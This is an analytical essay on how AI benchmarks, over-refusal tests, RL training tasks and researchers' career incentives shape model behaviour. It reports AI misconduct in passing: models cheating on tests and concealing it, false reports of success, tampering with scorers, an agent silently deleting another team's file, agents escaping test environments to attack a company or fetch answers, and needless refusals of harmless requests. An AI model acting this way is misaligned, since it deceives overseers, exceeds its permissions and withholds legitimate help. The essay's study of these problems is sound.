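Researchers have built tests to measure how often models refuse harmless requests, which some scoring rules leave out. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. For example, a model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. OR-Bench, from 2024, has 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, and it found that models that refused more of the truly harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

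Suppose model A refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 40 of 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous, while model B refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones. A scores higher on a test that includes only harmful requests. If we count each harmful answer as nine times as bad as a needless refusal, A's errors add up to 2 × 9 + 40 = 58 and B's to 5 × 9 + 5 = 50, so B is better. If the requests were about biological weapons, we might count a harmful answer as a thousand times as bad, and A would be better by a wide margin. A would also refuse far fewer than 40% of harmless requests in ordinary use, because most of them don't sound dangerous.

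Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, and says there is no framework for navigating such trade-offs. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how much accuracy to give up for safety. If a laboratory reports only how many harmful requests its model refused, the people who worked on safety can get credit for a change that made the chatbot less useful, and outsiders won't see the loss of usefulness.

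Evaluators can also use one score to account for both harmful actions and unfinished work. In AutomationBench-AA, agents carry out office tasks in simulated business software. Each task has guardrails, which are things the agent must leave intact. An agent that breaks any of them scores zero on the task, and otherwise it gets credit for the share of objectives it completed. An agent that does nothing completes no objectives and also scores zero, so it can't raise its score by refusing to work. But as in the legal test, a reckless attempt that fails scores no worse than no attempt.

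### Safety scores that rise with ability

A model can also improve on a safety test without any work on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) takes its title from the practice of presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. The paper tests how far common safety benchmarks allow this by comparing chat models' benchmark scores with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. If more capable models nearly always score higher on a safety benchmark, the benchmark may mostly be measuring capability. Across dozens of models and safety benchmarks, scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

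If a truthfulness test counts how many birthdays a model gets right, a larger model will score higher than a smaller one because it has learned more birthdays, and its developer could announce that it is more truthful. But if both models always invent a date when they don't know one, they differ only in knowledge. Similarly, Artificial Analysis found in 2025 that larger models tended to be more accurate on its test but weren't always more reliable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger Chinese model, because it was less likely to guess when it didn't know.

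This matters for premise 3 because researchers can earn credit for safety by doing what they would have done anyway. A team that trains a larger model might report the same gain in truthfulness as a team that spends a year teaching a model to admit ignorance. If peers reward the gain without asking what produced it, spending a year on honesty is a poor career choice.

A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If larger models give fewer false answers to medical questions, their users are safer, whatever the reason. The correlation does undermine the claim that work on safety produced the improvement, or that safety is keeping pace with what the models can do. But it isn't conclusive, because newer models are usually more capable and have often had more safety training too. The two scores would then rise together even if the safety training caused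 the whole gain on the safety test.

A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, as *Safetywashing* points out. A test that assigned scores at random would have almost no correlation with capability. If funders and conferences favored safety benchmarks merely because they were unrelated to capability, researchers could meet that standard with tests that measured nothing useful.

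## How reinforcement learning tasks are chosen to resemble tests

Developers can use the same task and automatic check to test a model or to train it. During training, the check determines which of the model's attempts become more likely. A team that wants a high test score can therefore build training tasks that resemble the test, and the model may then learn to ignore whatever the test doesn't measure.

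### Somebody has to choose the tasks

Each reinforcement learning task needs a prompt, a setting in which the model can act and a grader, so the model gets rewarded practice only at things that somebody thought of and knew how to grade. In pretraining, by contrast, developers can use nearly all the text they can get. They may give some of it extra weight, as the Olmo 3 team did with science and mathematics, but nobody has to decide what the model should learn from each page.

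Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said he was puzzled that models did so well on difficult evaluations and yet made strange mistakes. In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he gave the example of a model that is asked to fix a bug and introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model might bring back the first.

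Sutskever thought that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded, but he also suggested that the choice of tasks was responsible. From what he had heard, every company had teams producing new training tasks. He imagined such a team hoping that its model would do well at release and asking what training would help. He said that people therefore "take inspiration from the evals," probably without meaning to. If models are also bad at applying what they learn to new situations, this training would raise their scores much more than their usefulness. He compared the models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practices for 100.

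Patel, who was interviewing Sutskever, replied that the real reward hacking might come from "the human researchers who are too focused on the evals." This was Patel's summary of the idea, though people often credit the remark to Sutskever.

Both statements are testimony, and some of Sutskever's is hearsay. He knows the industry well, but his company is betting on new research rather than scaling up existing methods, so it benefits if people think those methods are limited. He also said nothing about anyone's career. He described a team that wants a good launch, and such a team might be thinking of customers.

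### How laboratories buy training tasks

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at leading laboratories, newer laboratories and startups that build training tasks. Contracts for these tasks often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and one startup estimates that a laboratory then spends about $2,400 on computing to train a model with it. A laboratory that trains on bad tasks therefore wastes money on computing as well as on the tasks themselves, so it has a reason to care about quality whatever its researchers want.

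Some training tasks clearly resemble tests. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a code repository with a bug to fix, as in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Prime Intellect offers to pay for new training environments, including ones based on prominent benchmarks. The same startups build training environments and benchmarks, and an employee of one estimated that requests for training outnumber those for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A researcher at a newer laboratory thought the best people to design training tasks were probably those who had created popular benchmarks.

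But laboratories are also buying many tasks that would do little for a researcher's reputation. The interviewees saw rapid growth in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said that laboratories concentrate on what is valuable and what they can measure. Coding tasks were also becoming more like a programmer's job, with project-tracking software and messages to read. Mathematics, which brings researchers a lot of prestige, might be shrinking as a share of training, partly because skill at it was less useful for other tasks.

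These accounts support a weaker form of premise 3, in which laboratories favor tasks whose results they can measure. It seems to matter less whether their peers can see those results, since few outsiders will learn how well a model files expenses. The evidence is limited because many interviewees sell training tasks, and some admitted they don't know exactly how their customers use them.

### One coding task, from benchmark to reward

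SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI selected with the help of professional engineers. One comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python programs. A user had complained that when Pylint drew diagrams of a program, it ignored type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable should hold.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. The model receives the complaint and the repository as it was before Pylint's developers fixed the problem, and it changes the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The model gets credit only if its change passes all of them.

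To train a model on this format, a developer can take a bug from a different project and give a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, the average reward is 0.25.

| Attempt | Passes the tests | Reward compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| Short, readable fix | Yes | +0.75 |
| Fix that works but will be hard to maintain | Yes | +0.75 |
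| Correct fix that uses a different function name from the one in the tests | No | −0.25 |
| Asks the user what the diagram should show | No | −0.25 |
| Admits that it couldn't find the cause | No | −0.25 |
| Three attempts that leave the bug in place and report success | No | −0.25 each |

When tests alone determine the reward for a coding task, a messy fix that passes earns as much as a readable one. A model that asks a question or admits failure gets the same low reward as one that falsely reports success. This doesn't favor lying over admitting failure, but it gives a model that already tends to report success no reason to stop. If the tests are too weak to catch the bug, the false report earns full reward.

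In the Pylint task, the hidden tests required a function named get_annotation, which the issue report never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.

A developer could reward more than passing tests. For example, a simulated user could answer questions, and a language model could grade readability against a rubric. Barber and Denain found growing interest in tasks that involve several exchanges with a user. But a researcher told them that some solutions that pass the same tests involve better design decisions than others, and that design quality is much harder to grade. Rewarding only passed tests is convenient, which is enough to explain why it is common.

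How developers select tasks also affects whether a model learns to admit failure. If all eight attempts at a task fail, they all score 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, which also helps them avoid impossible ones. This is sensible, but admitting defeat would be the right answer on impossible tasks. A developer who wanted to teach a model to admit defeat would have to include some on purpose and reward the admission.

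Some finished models conceal their failures. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. We might expect this from rewards that ignore honesty about failure, but we can't tell from testing a finished model which part of its training was responsible.

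### What maintainers thought of passing patches

Having maintainers review code that passed a test can show more directly what the test leaves out. Maintainers decide which changes become part of a software project. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 code changes written by AI. The changes came from five models attempting problems from SWE-bench Verified, and nearly all of the analysis covered changes that had passed the automatic tests.

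The maintainers weren't told which changes came from AI. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of these. METR used that figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the tests did. Some rejected changes had poor style or didn't follow the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

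Human programmers normally revise their work after a review, but each model had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and doesn't consider them a basic limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the gap.

One result fits poorly with premise 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which SWE-bench Verified doesn't score. OpenAI's GPT-5 had considerably worse code quality than Anthropic's models, though both companies faced the same benchmark. Anthropic either worked on code quality even though the benchmark didn't reward it, or got the improvement as a side effect of other training. An obvious reason to work on it is that programmers pay for coding models and have to read their output.

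### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench

By early 2026, the benchmark was not reliably measuring even what it was supposed to. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because one of its models had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. More than a third of the audited problems had tests that required particular implementation details, as in the Pylint case, and nearly a fifth had tests for features that the description didn't mention.

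About 82 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16%, are flawed, and there may be more among those OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% were flawed, but its page on SWE-bench Verified now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed."

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a feature that appeared only in a later version of the software.

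Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best published score had risen 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so remembered solutions could add as much to a score as all of that progress. OpenAI didn't show that memory explained all 31, and a model can remember a solution even if nobody deliberately trained it on the test.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on it were already rising quickly, and the best result on its 731 public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

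A score of 80.3% means that the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. Others required details missing from the prompt, which the model had to guess or remember. If a developer trains on tasks with the same faults, the model gets rewarded for guessing what the test writer had in mind, even when that differs from what the user asked for.

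OpenAI deserves some credit for criticizing SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had built. But METR notes that Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, so OpenAI was also giving up a comparison that a rival usually won.

### How small tests flatter new training methods

Researchers who invent a training method usually earn credit by showing that it raises a test score, and a small test makes this easier than it should be. A popular choice is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest with 30 problems across two exams, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

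Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each problem, and a researcher tests it once before and once after applying a new method. Even if the method does nothing, the model's score will rise by at least 10 points about a quarter of the time. If four teams each test a useless method this way, there is a 70% chance that at least one will see such a gain. A team that does has something to publish, and the others probably don't. As in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, useless methods can gain credit without anyone acting in bad faith.

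Real models solve some problems nearly always and others almost never, so their scores vary less than in the example. Researchers can also reduce the noise by averaging over many runs. With 16 runs, the example's typical error falls from about 9 points to just over 2.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) retested published methods under the same conditions. Scores depended on details such as the random seed, prompt format and hardware. Most reinforcement learning methods improved scores only modestly, far less than their developers had claimed, and tended to overfit, especially on AIME 2024. Training on worked examples gave more consistent gains on other tests.

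Repeated runs can't help if the test questions are too similar to the training questions. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) checked for this by training one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions. The two copies did almost equally well on the test, even though one had already seen the questions. If the scores were 80% and 82%, for instance, a better training method could gain at most about 2 points, however much more the model had learned. When the researchers changed the difficulty or the assumptions of the questions, the methods did much worse than expected from their benchmark scores.

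Noise this large can hide or create a gain of a few points, but it can't explain a rise like the one on SWE-bench Pro. Both papers mainly cast doubt on claims that one method is slightly better than another, and many researchers need to show that kind of improvement to get published.

### Scores and real work in 2026

If laboratories choose training tasks to resemble tests, we would expect models to do worse at work that doesn't resemble one. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

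*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models in November, including the two newest. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A test with one correct answer wouldn't reveal most of these weaknesses.

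The comparison between the two newest models is more informative about training. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Fable averaged 82% on the real tasks and Astra 65%. OpenAI may have trained more closely toward the benchmarks, or Anthropic's model may just suit the kind of research and writing that Epoch does. One organization's tasks aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

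Hong and colleagues also give reasons other than training toward tests for the gap between models' test scores and their performance at work. Benchmark designers often want to compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. A model could score very well on such a test and fail at a job even if its developers had never looked at the test.

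However, the skills that models learn from checkable tasks seem to carry over to unsolved problems, whose answers the models couldn't have memorized. OpenAI's agents proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But mathematics and physics are close to what laboratories train on, so success there is weaker evidence about whether a model will write readable code or admit when it is stuck.

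Paid work is better evidence. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduced the measure, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

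An agent trained only to pass narrow tests would be unlikely to improve that much at freelance work, so the result counts against the more pessimistic reading of Sutskever's remarks, that scores rise without models becoming more useful. But laboratories were also buying many more tasks based on office work, so training may simply have covered more of what freelancers do, rather than making models better at applying old skills to new situations. The distinction hardly matters to a user with a project to finish, but it matters more for work that nobody has turned into a training task.

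### Could a ranking of cheating make honesty earn credit?

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks agents by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or doing something without permission. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

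| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates are estimates. Faisal puts the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is uncertain, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Rates also vary widely between models from one company, which suggests that a developer can change how often its models cheat.

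This ranking for cheating, like a separate one for hallucinations, could make working on honesty a better career choice, because a researcher who spent a year reducing cheating can now show peers the result. Journalists have already given OpenAI and Anthropic favorable headlines for it.

But those companies' models had low rates before the ranking existed, so the companies must have had other reasons to discourage cheating. In July, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to deceive the test's scorer. In August, Anthropic published research in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Barber and Denain's interviewees also wanted protection against reward hacking more than any other quality in a training task. Reward hacking wastes a laboratory's money, because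 the model earns reward without learning the intended skill.

Developers may also learn to do well on the ranking without making their agents more honest in general. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents the simplest kind of preparation. But the company sells private evaluations to AI developers, who could use them to find out what kinds of cheating it looks for. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

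An agent can also have a low cheating rate without being honest. In the storage scenario, it could avoid cheating by leaving the other team's file alone, even if it never told anyone that it had failed to free up the space. To reward agents for admitting failure, an evaluator could include some impossible tasks and count an accurate report of failure as a success.

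## Career incentives compared with profit, convenience and user demand

Premise 5 of the career claim is that chatbots behave differently from how they would if researchers gained no credit from their work. We can look for cases where a desire for credit would lead developers to a different choice than other motives would, since nobody can train every model twice, once with ambitious researchers and once with indifferent ones.

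### Four reasons to reward a behavior

Developers may reward a behavior because researchers gain credit from it, because it makes the company money, because it is easy to measure, or because users want it. Behavior that users want often makes money too. But a company can also earn money from behavior its users dislike, such as recommending an advertiser's products, and lose money on behavior they like, such as long answers from a free chatbot.

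| Reason | What we would expect if this reason were decisive | When developers would start rewarding "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Effort on results that peers admire, even where customers are indifferent | When other researchers admire models that admit ignorance |
| Money | Effort on whatever brings in revenue, even where users dislike it and peers are unimpressed | When law firms cancel contracts over invented facts |
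| Convenience | A change in what developers reward once something new becomes cheap to check, even if nobody's tastes have changed | When a program can cheaply check whether the model was right to abstain |
| User demand | Effort on what users prefer, even where it loses money and is hard to measure | When users prefer an honest admission to a confident guess |

User demand is the best explanation for GPT-4o's flattery, since people who tried the update seemed to like it and few researchers would admire a chatbot for flattering people. Profit may have mattered too, because people tend to keep using a chatbot they enjoy.

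User demand can't easily explain Llama 4's leaderboard entry, because nobody could download the version that earned the score. Meta's researchers may have wanted credit, but the company may equally have wanted to attract customers.

Developers seem to use right-or-wrong grading mainly because it is convenient. It saves them a great deal of work, and they use it even in training runs that outsiders never see.

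Sadeghi's interviews best support career credit as an explanation, because only the language researchers reported pressure from reviewers to compare their work with the best models, and nobody had customers to please. Convenience could still explain part of the difference, since a privacy researcher can prove that a method works, while a language researcher usually has to test it.

### What scientists will give up to publish

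If scientists value credit apart from pay, some of them should accept lower pay for a job that lets them earn it. Ordinary salary data can hide this, because the best scientists can get both high pay and the freedom to publish. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different job offers to the same person, since many postdoctoral biologists receive several offers before they accept one. The following invented salaries show why comparing offers to the same person matters.

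| | Job that allows publishing | Job that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger biologist | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Weaker biologist | $80,000 | $88,000 |

Each biologist was offered about 9% less for the job that allows publishing than for the one that doesn't. But if the stronger biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the other, their salaries will be $100,000 and $88,000. An outsider who saw only those two salaries might conclude that employers pay extra to scientists who publish.

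Stern found this pattern in real job offers. Jobs with more room for science paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. The finding depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person.

A job offer is only indirect evidence of what scientists want, since the employer sets the salary. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied the trade-off between pay and publishing among more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to enter the job market. Some were unwilling to give up publishing, but others cared much less about it. An earlier version of the paper, which surveyed 1,400 life scientists, also found large differences in the price they put on being able to publish while working for a company.

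These differences matter because people choose their employers. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and access to resources. The people who train commercial chatbots may therefore care less about scientific credit than Stern's biologists did.

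Many AI researchers publish less once they leave academia. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 of them over two decades by linking their publications to US Census employment records. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, reports that those who moved to industry permanently wrote 65% fewer papers a year and produced 530% more patents. The top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001.

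A researcher who moves to industry may still care about credit. Even someone who would give up 9% of their salary to publish would leave a university for several times the pay. Industry also offers more computing power and a chance to become known for a famous model.

Accepting lower pay also doesn't prove that a scientist values credit for its own sake, because publications can lead to better-paid jobs later. A scientist who gives up $10,000 a year for three years, then earns an extra $10,000 in each of the next five, comes out $20,000 ahead. Stern's comparison can't distinguish this scientist from one who simply enjoys recognition. This hardly matters for premise 5, since both scientists have a reason to prefer work that outsiders can see, whatever their employer wants.

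### When investors read the scores

A young laboratory may depend on money from investors, who can't easily judge a model themselves and may rely on its benchmark scores. Effort on results that customers don't care about may therefore be a way to raise money rather than a sign of credit-seeking. Chan (2026) discusses this link between benchmarks and funding in *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation*.

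Investors who rely on benchmark scores could unintentionally encourage startups to train toward the test. In a hypothetical example, an investor is choosing among 100 strong startups and 100 weak ones. If none of them prepares specially for the benchmark, 80 of the strong startups and 20 of the weak ones get a high score, so a startup with a high score has an 80% chance of being strong. If the weak startups then prepare and 70 of them get a high score, that chance falls to 53%.

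An investor who understands this will trust the scores less, but startups still benefit from preparing. A startup without a high score now has only a 40% chance of being strong, so investors will prefer one with a high score. A weak startup that stopped preparing would cut its chance of a high score from 70% to 20%.

Effort on a benchmark that customers ignore is evidence that researchers want professional credit only if investors ignore the benchmark too. The timing of the effort might help distinguish the desire for credit from the desire for funding. A company that wants funding would probably try hardest just before it raises money and lose interest once sales cover its costs. Researchers who want credit would probably keep trying after sales cover costs, especially if the results are published under their names.

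### Moonshot's lower hacking score

Sometimes a company lowers a score on purpose. On October 23, 2026, Moonshot AI, a laboratory in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by giving its earlier model Kimi K3 much more post-training. It released the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so anyone can now download and modify the model. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it and can do little to monitor how they use it.

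Moonshot therefore tried to limit the model's ability to attack computer systems. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. It also tested a similar version without these measures to see how much they had reduced the model's performance. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results from Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

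| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved it from ahead of DeepSeek's model to behind it. The released model still kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

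Moonshot said that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." It may simply have wanted to prevent harm, a motive that none of the four reasons in the table above covers. But Moonshot was also under pressure from governments. British and American institutes had tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and Kimi K3 attracted more scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

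China had also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the launch. Moonshot could hardly have filtered its data and retrained the model in a week, so the proposal probably didn't prompt the cuts unless the company had expected it.

The cuts did little harm to Moonshot's public standing, because outsiders don't rank models by its in-house hacking test and the released model still did very well on the tests they follow. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model also came second on Artificial Analysis' overall index at launch, with 55 points to Opus 5.5's 58.

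The researchers may even have gained credit from the cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes most of the launch post as a list of benchmark gains, but calls its account of the hacking score unusually frank. By publishing both figures, Moonshot could show that it could build a model that scored 90.5% and also be praised for not releasing it.

The case shows that a company can decide not to maximize something it measures. It would be stronger evidence against the career claim if Moonshot had given up several points on Terminal-Bench, where its peers, customers and investors would have seen the loss.

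### Pay and private tests

Employers may be able to offset the influence of researchers' desire for credit. In the earlier example of a researcher with ten hours a week, credit doubled the value of raising a score, so the researcher spent two fewer hours on honesty checks. If a bonus doubled the value of checking too, the researcher would spend those two hours on checks again.

The company would need to measure the checking, and could do so with a private test. Rivals can't train on its questions, but researchers get less outside credit for a score that other laboratories can't compare with their own. Moonshot AI, for example, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on an internal test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. Moonshot also has a stress test for factual mistakes, on which the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%, according to Constantin. A test like that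 could give researchers a reason to stop a chatbot from inventing birthdays even if no public ranking counted the errors.

But Moonshot published both results at launch, so the tests served as publicity as well as internal checks. Private tests, like public ones, cover only what their designers thought to include. OpenAI had many internal tests for GPT-4o, but none measured sycophancy.

A company also has less control over pay than the example assumes. Suppose one researcher spends a year teaching a chatbot to admit ignorance, while another raises its score on a famous benchmark. Their managers may know that the honesty work was worth more, but rival laboratories see only the benchmark score. They offer the second researcher more money, and the company has to match the offer or lose that person. Its salaries then depend on what outsiders can see, even though its managers judged the work correctly.

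We don't know how often this happens. Akcigit and colleagues found that industry scientists who publish are highly paid, which is consistent with it because other employers can judge their work. But those scientists may be highly paid because they are unusually productive. A company could use people's desire for credit to reduce the problem, by publicly crediting them for work on honesty.

### What customers notice

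Customers can leave a company whose models only test well, and switching can be easy. Willison, a programmer, tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day it came out, using a command that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's. He noted that the model cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. He also ran his own test, asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and thought the best result was pretty solid, though both of the pelican's legs were on the same side of the frame.

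Zuckerberg's remark that chasing leaderboard scores had led Meta astray also supports this objection. Laboratories' growing demand for training tasks based on office work supports it too, since these tasks earn researchers little credit.

Customers can only punish faults they notice. A programmer often finds out quickly that code doesn't run, but someone who asks a chatbot for a person's birthday may never learn that the date was wrong. A customer might ask 100 factual questions a month and check five of the answers. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, the customer has a 59% chance of finding no errors that month. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the chance is 77%. The customer will therefore have trouble telling which chatbot is more accurate, and may choose by benchmark score instead.

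Customers may also like a fault, such as GPT-4o's flattery. A company that followed customers closely would then reward the behavior more, while researchers who wanted their peers' respect might resist it.

### When several motives favor the same choice

For some behaviors, such as coding, we can't tell from developers' actions which motive drives them. Researchers admire models that write good code, companies make money from them, automated tests can check much of their work, and users want code that runs. Any one of these reasons would lead developers to work hard on coding.

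Profit and career motives also overlap within one person. A researcher who owns shares in the company gains money when a launch goes well, and may also gain a reputation that leads to a better-paid job. Even the researcher might not know which motive mattered more.

Premise 5 requires only that developers would have chosen differently without credit, not that credit was their main motive. The next table uses invented numbers to show how one can be true without the other. Positive numbers favor grading answers only as right or wrong, negative numbers favor a rule that gives some reward for admitting ignorance, and developers choose whichever the total favors.

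| Motive | Honesty is expensive to check | Honesty is cheap to check |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | +2 | +2 |
| Money | +1 | +1 |
| Convenience | +4 | 0 |
| User demand | −2 | −2 |
| Total | +5 | +1 |
| Total without credit | +3 | −1 |

As long as honesty takes a lot of work to check, developers choose right-or-wrong grading with or without the career motive, so premise 5 is false for this choice. Removing convenience alone wouldn't change the decision either, since the total would still be +1. Someone who removed one motive at a time would find none of them necessary, but removing credit and convenience together would reverse the choice.

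Once honesty is easy to check, career credit decides the outcome, even though researchers want credit no more than before. An easy and reliable check for honest admissions of ignorance would therefore be a useful test of the claim that career incentives shape what training rewards. If laboratories adopted the check quickly, inconvenience would probably have been the main obstacle. If they kept grading answers only as right or wrong while their customers asked for honesty, credit would become a much more plausible explanation.
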